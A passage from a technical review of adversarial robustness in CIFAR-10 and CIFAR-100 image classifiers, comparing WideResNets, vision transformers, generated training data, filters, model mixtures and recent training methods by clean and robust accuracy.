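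The 90.46% figure is close to the formula's ceiling of about 90%, but this is weak evidence that both reflect the same limit. The study had only three participants, all from the research team. Their accuracy depends on which network was attacked, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the WRN-94-16. As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the result therefore does not show how people would do if an attacker targeted them directly. The figure also depends on the assumption that people would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images.

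The invalid images still matter for Yang and colleagues' argument that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, which is based on the distances between CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes. If a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into a convincing dog, some possible pictures of different classes are closer together than those photographs are. A classifier then can't both call the altered picture a horse, as the benchmark requires, and correctly classify every convincing picture of a dog.

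The same problem can arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the ordinary ten-step training attack. Training on such images with their original labels might lower clean accuracy, although they did not test this. They suggest removing such images.

### Changing the architecture

Redesigning the WideResNet has improved accuracy very little. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues changed the layout of the WRN-70-16 while keeping 267 million parameters. They trained the new network, RaWRN-70-16, on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, as Wang and colleagues had trained the original. It reached 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, which are 0.02 and 0.38 percentage points higher than the original design.

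Transformers have brought larger gains. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention, instead of sliding small filters across the image. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B/2 with 85 million parameters and a ViT-L/2 with 302 million on Wang and colleagues' 50 million EDM images. The table gives each run's training time relative to the shortest, based on the training speeds Wu, Song and colleagues reported.

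| Network | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The runs in the two middle rows took about the same amount of computation. One used a network 3.6 times as large and the other trained three times as long, and longer training helped slightly more on both measures. This roughly agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, in which the two are almost equally valuable, even though they fitted it only to WideResNets. Combining a larger network with longer training gave the best result.

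With the same images and number of epochs, the ViT-B/2 also beat Wang and colleagues' much larger WRN-70-16, by 1.10 points of clean accuracy and 0.62 points of robust accuracy. But Wu, Song and colleagues used $\beta = 3$, while Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 5$, the ViT-B/2 scored 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, which reduces its lead to 0.14 and 0.29 points. Most of the transformer's clean-accuracy advantage here therefore came from the lower $\beta$.

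| $\beta$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, clean | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| ViT-B/2, robust | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raised the transformer's clean accuracy by 1.82 points without reducing robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues made the same change to a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.34 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.03. The transformer may need less regularisation, though the WideResNet also trained on far fewer images. None of these studies tested $\beta = 2$ on a large WideResNet with 50 million images, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the architecture.

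The two studies also used different optimisers, but this doesn't explain the result. Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the usual stochastic gradient descent with a newer method called Lion. Without Lion, the ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy. Lion made almost no difference to a WRN-28-10, which reached 92.47% clean and 67.42% robust accuracy with it, and 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy without it.

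Their longest run, like the WRN-94-16's, processed 500 million images. The ViT-L/2 was 2.08 points more accurate on clean images and 1.26 points more robust, although it had fewer parameters and trained on only 50 million distinct generated images, of slightly lower quality. This suggests that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can achieve better results than WideResNets allow, although the different $\beta$ again probably accounts for part of the clean gain.

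Transformers depend on generated images even more than WideResNets do. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 photographs alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy. It reached 93.28% with equal numbers of photographs and generated images in each batch, and 94.41% with only generated images. They did not use early stopping, so overfitting probably lowered the first result. Even so, a transformer would have looked like a poor choice in 2020, before good generated images were available. Dividing the later progress into separate shares for data and architecture would miss that the architecture helped only once those images were available.

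### Filters, and a failed replication

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tried to make small networks more robust without much extra computation. Both during and after training, they added random noise to each image, smoothed it with a filter that keeps edges sharp, and then classified it.

They trained a WRN-28-4 and a WRN-28-10 without the filter for 400 epochs, using a million generated images. The larger network, with six times as many parameters, was 1.52 points more accurate on clean images and 3.32 points more robust. Size evidently matters more among very small networks than among larger ones. Each doubling of parameters added about 0.6 points of clean accuracy here, compared with about 0.2 between the two transformers.

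The filter seemed to help robustness a great deal. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs from 64.40% to 73.08%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. But noise makes the network's predictions random, and RobustBench normally excludes such models. Under a version of AutoAttack designed for random models, accuracy was 70.9%. Stalder and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter may hide useful gradients from an attacker. The filter still helped against an attack they designed to get around this, but it might help less against a stronger one.

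The filter did not improve clean accuracy in Stalder and colleagues' largest network, a WRN-82-12. That network had 90.12% clean accuracy and 73.00% robust accuracy under the stronger test, while Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-12, trained without the filter, had 93.04% clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of the difference to small changes in training and to using a third as many generated images.

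Stalder and colleagues' results without the filter show that comparisons between research groups can be unreliable. They used Wang and colleagues' settings to train a WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images. It reached 90.12% clean and 64.40% robust accuracy, while Wang and colleagues had reported 92.44% and 67.31%. Stalder and colleagues could not explain the gap, except to note that they had combined code from two earlier papers. The 2.3-point shortfall in clean accuracy is more than twice the gain Wang and colleagues got from a network with seven times as many parameters.

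## How close are robust models to standard accuracy?

The most robust network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. That is 1.1 points below the leaderboard's standard model and 5.8 points below the best standard model on record. In 2020 these gaps were 9.5 and 14.2 points, so adversarial training has narrowed them by 88% and 59%.

### Five baselines for one robust model

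RobustBench's standard model, a WRN-28-10, has 94.78% clean accuracy, and the best standard classifier in *VanillaBench* has 99.50%. Other WRN-28-10s fall in between. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one as a reference for a new kind of robust network and got 95.37%. Wang and colleagues trained one to label generated images and got 96.15%. Carmon and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 web photographs and got 96.4%.

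The table compares each with the best robust network of 2020 that used no added images (85.29%) and with the current leader (93.68%).

| Standard model | Clean | Cost in 2020 | Cost now | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, RobustBench | 94.78% | 9.49 | 1.10 | 88% |
| WRN-28-10, Hou and Liu | 95.37% | 10.08 | 1.69 | 83% |
| WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues | 96.15% | 10.86 | 2.47 | 77% |
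| WRN-28-10 with web photographs, Carmon and colleagues | 96.4% | 11.1 | 2.7 | 76% |
| Best model in *VanillaBench* | 99.50% | 14.21 | 5.82 | 59% |

The first three models have the same architecture and were trained on the same 50,000 photographs, but the third is 1.37 points more accurate than the first. That difference is larger than the 1.10-point drop in clean accuracy in the first row. RobustBench's standard model is also the least accurate of the six ordinary WRN-28-10s in the studies described so far, so the smallest drop in the table partly reflects a weak baseline.

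The gaps look bigger when measured by errors instead of accuracy. The robust network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 522 for RobustBench's standard model, 385 for Wang and colleagues' standard model, and about 50 for the best model in VanillaBench.

The leaderboard also omits the best published result, a ViT-L/2 transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues with 95.76% clean accuracy. That is 0.98 points above RobustBench's standard model and only 0.39 points below Wang and colleagues'. An adversarially trained network can therefore match an ordinary WRN-28-10 on clean images. But the transformer is about eight times as large and was trained mostly on generated images, while the WRN-28-10 was trained only on photographs. A fair test would use the same network and data for both kinds of training.

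### What VanillaBench measures

Niklas Bunzel built *VanillaBench* because papers on robust models rarely report a standard model's accuracy. For each of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the default setting, he subtracted several standard reference accuracies from the model's clean accuracy. Most of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results, and the last is the accuracy of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture.

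| Reference | Reference accuracy | Mean cost of the 98 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 99.50% | 12.01 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | 11.79 |
| Median of all entries | 98.90% | 11.41 |
| Best model at the time of publication | 99.50% in most years | 11.92 |
| Same or similar architecture (96 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 |

The 7.59 points are an average over seven years of publications, including old models with almost no robustness, so they don't describe the current state of the field. Bunzel also reports that the ten most robust models lose a mean of 5.85 points of clean accuracy. That loss is measured against the 99.50% model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7.59. Against the same 99.50% model, the mean loss for all 98 models is 12.01 points, roughly twice that of the ten most robust.

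Those ten are also a mixed group. Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack accuracy, so the leaderboard shows which ones he must have included. Two are copies of other entries with the MeanSparse operation added, and one is the neural differential equation model, whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. Two more contain a standard network, which makes them more accurate on clean images than the rest. The remaining five are plain adversarially trained networks. Their mean clean accuracy is 93.09%, which is 6.41 points below the 99.50% model and 1.69 below RobustBench's standard one.

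The architecture-matched reference should be the fairest, but it has a serious weakness for large networks. Nobody had published standard accuracies for the WRN-70-16 or the WRN-94-16, so Bunzel used substitutes. For the WRN-70-16 he used the WRN-40-8, which has about a seventh of the parameters and 95.34% accuracy. His reference for the much smaller WRN-28-10 is 96.0%, so the larger robust network is compared with a lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues' robust WRN-28-10 (92.44%) is 3.56 points below its reference, and their WRN-70-16 (93.25%) is 2.09 points below. The gap shrinks by 1.47 points, but 0.66 of those points come only from the change of reference.

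Substitutes account for 55 of the 96 matched models. Bunzel repeated the calculation with only the 41 exact matches and got a mean clean-accuracy loss of 7.92 instead of 7.59. Substitution therefore barely affects the average, but it matters much more at the top of the leaderboard, where most of the networks are large.

The Papers with Code references have problems too. The site had trimmed its CIFAR lists to about 20 entries by the time Bunzel used them, so every statistic is sensitive to single models. In those lists, the best standard accuracy up to 2018 is 93.57%, although Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported 95.83% in 2016. Bunzel also separated models that used extra data from those that did not, but the best accuracy is 99.50% in both groups. He warns that the site's label for extra data may not capture every kind of pre-training. The 99.50% model was probably pre-trained on a huge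 outside collection, since it is hard to believe that anyone reached that accuracy with 50,000 photographs alone. If so, comparing robust models with that baseline measures the value of the outside images as well as the cost of adversarial training.

### Would a standard network gain from the same images?

None of the baselines above trained on generated images, while the best robust networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of them. If these images also help ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy appears to have shrunk partly because only the robust networks used them.

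Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained WRN-28-10 had 84.55% clean accuracy, 11.60 points below their standard one. With 20 million generated images it had 92.44%, 3.71 points below the same standard network, so the gap shrank by 7.89 points. Generated images might have improved the standard network too, but even if they had made it perfect, the gap would have been 7.56 points, which is still 4.04 points smaller than without them. At least half of the reduction would therefore remain, however much generated images help standard training.

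The effect on standard training is probably much smaller than that. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) tested it directly by training ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 with up to a million generated images added.

In *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, the effect of generated images on test accuracy depended on the generator. Images from EDM clearly raised accuracy, even on top of the usual cropping and flipping of the real photographs. Images from an older GAN lowered it. Images from a newer GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, gave no clear gain and made the classifiers worse once there were 500,000 or more.

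The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect modest gains. It bounds the gap between training and test error for a classifier trained on both real and GAN-generated images. As the number of real images grows, the bound shrinks more slowly with generated images than without them, so generated images should help little when real data is plentiful. When a network badly overfits a small dataset, however, even a constant-factor improvement is valuable. Adversarial training on 50,000 photographs overfits far more than ordinary training, which fits the larger gains for robust networks. The bounds may be loose, and the theorem covers GANs, not diffusion models.

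Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, asked how many generated images are worth one photograph. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues of the EDM experiments.) They trained EDM from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets of 50%, 10% and 1%, then trained an ordinary ResNet-110 on each subset plus its generated images. Adding the images consistently improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. They summarised the exchange rate in a fitted formula:

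$$\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \approx 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{base}}$ is the number of photographs the trainer starts with, and $n_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of generated images that help as much as $n_{\text{real}}$ extra photographs. If the trainer starts with 5,000 photographs, about 6,700 generated images help as much as 5,000 more photographs, and about 176,000 help as much as 20,000 more.

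The formula fails for the full training set, where it would be most useful. It implies that 21,000 generated images are worth another 50,000 photographs, which contradicts the team's conclusion that photographs are always worth more than generated images. The team offers the formula only as rough guidance, and CIFAR-10 has no more training photographs to check it against.

On BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells, the same team added four generated images for every real one and raised accuracy from 97.83% to 98.56%, removing a third of the errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, a much harder set with 200 classes, *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023) reports that accuracy rose from 53.98% to 63.15% for an ordinary ResNeXt-50. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports lower test error for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10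 after adding synthetic versions of only those images that networks learn late in training. But its generator, GLIDE, was not trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so that gain may come partly from outside data.

These studies used different networks from the robust ones, so they can only suggest a range. Adding web photographs to the training data raised the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' standard WRN-28-10 by 0.4 points. If generated images removed a third of the errors, as on BloodMNIST, Wang and colleagues' standard WRN-28-10 would go from 96.15% to about 97.4%. The gap between it and their robust WRN-28-10 would then be about 5.0 points instead of 3.7, a third larger. Generated images would still have narrowed the gap by 6.6 points, instead of 7.9.

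### Weaker attacks and harder datasets

The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack the network trains against. Hou and Liu trained a WRN-28-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets on photographs alone.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 clean | Cost | CIFAR-100 clean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.37% | | 78.38% | |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 0.70 | 74.54% | 3.84 |
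| 2/255 | 93.22% | 2.15 | 71.43% | 6.95 |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 4.46 | 67.18% | 11.20 |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 8.97 | 60.24% | 18.14 |

On CIFAR-10 the cost doubles each time the budget doubles from 2/255 upwards. On CIFAR-100 even the smallest budget costs almost 4 points.

RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 table for $\ell_2$ attacks, where the total length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) can be at most 0.5. Within this limit, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3 of 255 levels, or change a few pixels by more. A perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74, about three and a half times the $\ell_2$ limit.

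Wang and colleagues trained networks for this setting and for CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The first row of the table shows Gowal and colleagues' 2020 network.

| Network | Generated images | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$: clean / robust | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2020) | none | 90.9% / 74.50% | 60.86% / 30.03% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 93.76% / 79.98% | 68.06% / 35.65% |
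| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 95.16% / 83.63% | 72.58% / 38.83% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 95.54% / 84.86% | 75.22% / 42.67% |
| Standard WRN-28-10 | none | 96.15% | 80.47% |

Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the robust WRN-28-10 is only 0.99 points less accurate than the standard WRN-28-10. The larger robust network is 0.61 points less accurate than that standard network, but 0.76 points more accurate than RobustBench's standard WRN-28-10. *VanillaBench* reports one robust model in this setting that beats its matched reference by 0.40 points. That margin matches the gap between a WRN-70-16 trained with web photographs, at 95.74% clean accuracy, and the substitute reference, a WRN-40-8 at 95.34%. The same WRN-70-16 would be 0.26 points behind the 96.0% that VanillaBench uses for a WRN-28-10.

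Robust models are further from standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' best robust network, a WRN-70-16, is 5.25 points less accurate than a standard WRN-28-10, which has a seventh of the parameters. The gap would probably be wider against a standard WRN-70-16. When both networks are WRN-28-10s, the gap is 7.89 points, about twice that on CIFAR-10. In 2020, the best robust WRN-70-16 was 19.61 points below the standard WRN-28-10, so that gap has shrunk by almost three quarters.

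VanillaBench reports a much larger mean gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 17.47 points against matched architectures, but this figure appears to mistakenly include comparisons with a CIFAR-10 accuracy. Bunzel puts the most robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched reference, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, is also exactly the difference between 95.34% and the 2020 network's 60.86%. The ten exact matches avoid the problem and have a mean gap of 13.96 points.

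### Mixing a robust network with a standard one

Two RobustBench entries have more than 95% clean accuracy because they combine a robust network with a standard one. In the simplest form, the combined prediction is a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

The standard network $g$ has weight $1-\alpha$ in the mixture, and the robust network $h$ has weight $\alpha$. An attacker can make $g$ predict almost anything, so in the worst case $g$ puts all of its probability on one wrong class. The mixture still predicts the correct class if $h$'s lead for that class, $m$, satisfies $\alpha m > 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the lead must exceed 0.67. On an unmodified image where $h$ gives two classes similar probabilities, $g$ determines the prediction and is usually right.

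The method works well only if the robust network is very confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) strengthens this pattern by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's logits before mixing. A grid search picks $\alpha$ and the transformation's three constants, so neither network needs retraining. The transformation changes how the robust network's confidence is distributed but hardly affects that network's standalone accuracy.

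| Classifier | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 499.5 million | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 566.9 million | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains an additional small network to choose the mixing weight for each image. RobustBench lists the robust model in both mixtures as a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, which fits Wang and colleagues' network. If it is theirs, MixedNUTS gained 1.94 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.98 points of robustness, while adaptive smoothing gained 1.98 and lost 2.63.

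Both mixtures score higher on clean images than RobustBench's standard model, but the right baseline is their own standard half, a ResNet-152 pre-trained on large outside datasets, because anyone with the mixture could use that network alone. Its accuracy is probably close to the 98.90% median in VanillaBench, in which case MixedNUTS is about 3.7 points less accurate on clean images. Since 2024, the ViT-L/2 has also overtaken the mixtures. It is more accurate on clean images and at least 5 points more robust, with fewer parameters and no outside data.

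### Training methods of 2026

Several new methods try to recover clean accuracy by changing how adversarial training treats clean or nearly clean inputs. With one of these methods, Hou and Liu trained a WRN-28-10 to 94.56% clean accuracy without generated images, 0.81 points below their standard network. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 is 46.63%, compared with 45.09% for ordinary adversarial training.

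The network takes the attack budget as a second input. A small added module turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each feature channel, so one set of weights can behave like a standard network or a robust one. Training uses budgets sampled from 0 to 8/255, with extra weight on clean images. The 94.56% accuracy is with the budget input set to 0, and the 46.63% is with it set to 8/255. Results for a ResNet-18 show what happens when this setting doesn't match the actual attack.

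| ResNet-18 | Clean | Under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Conditional network, told "no attack" | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Conditional network, told "8/255" | 87.44% | 45.16% |

A user who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked must use the setting in the last row, which lowers clean accuracy by 7.65 points instead of 1.24. That loss is still 3.37 points smaller than with ordinary adversarial training, and robustness is slightly higher. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs to know the threat level and leave estimating it to future work.

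*ExGrad* (2026) subtracts the gradient of the clean loss during adversarial training and has a radius setting, $R$. On a WRN-28-4 with $R = 0.8$, it improved both clean and AutoAttack accuracy over AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. Raising $R$ to 1.2 increased PGD accuracy to 59.23% but lowered clean accuracy, so $R$ partly works like TRADES's $\beta$.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked for training images on which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy with little gain in robustness. They selected images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Their full method uses a reduced,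 fixed perturbation for the selected images and adds a penalty that encourages predictions to change smoothly between two altered versions of the same image.

The gains are small on larger networks. With a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy went from 87.49% to 87.54%, well within the variation between runs, and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. These networks trained only on photographs, so the method could help close the remaining gap only if its gains add to those from generated images. They may not, because the fragile images may matter less once the network has millions of other images to learn from.
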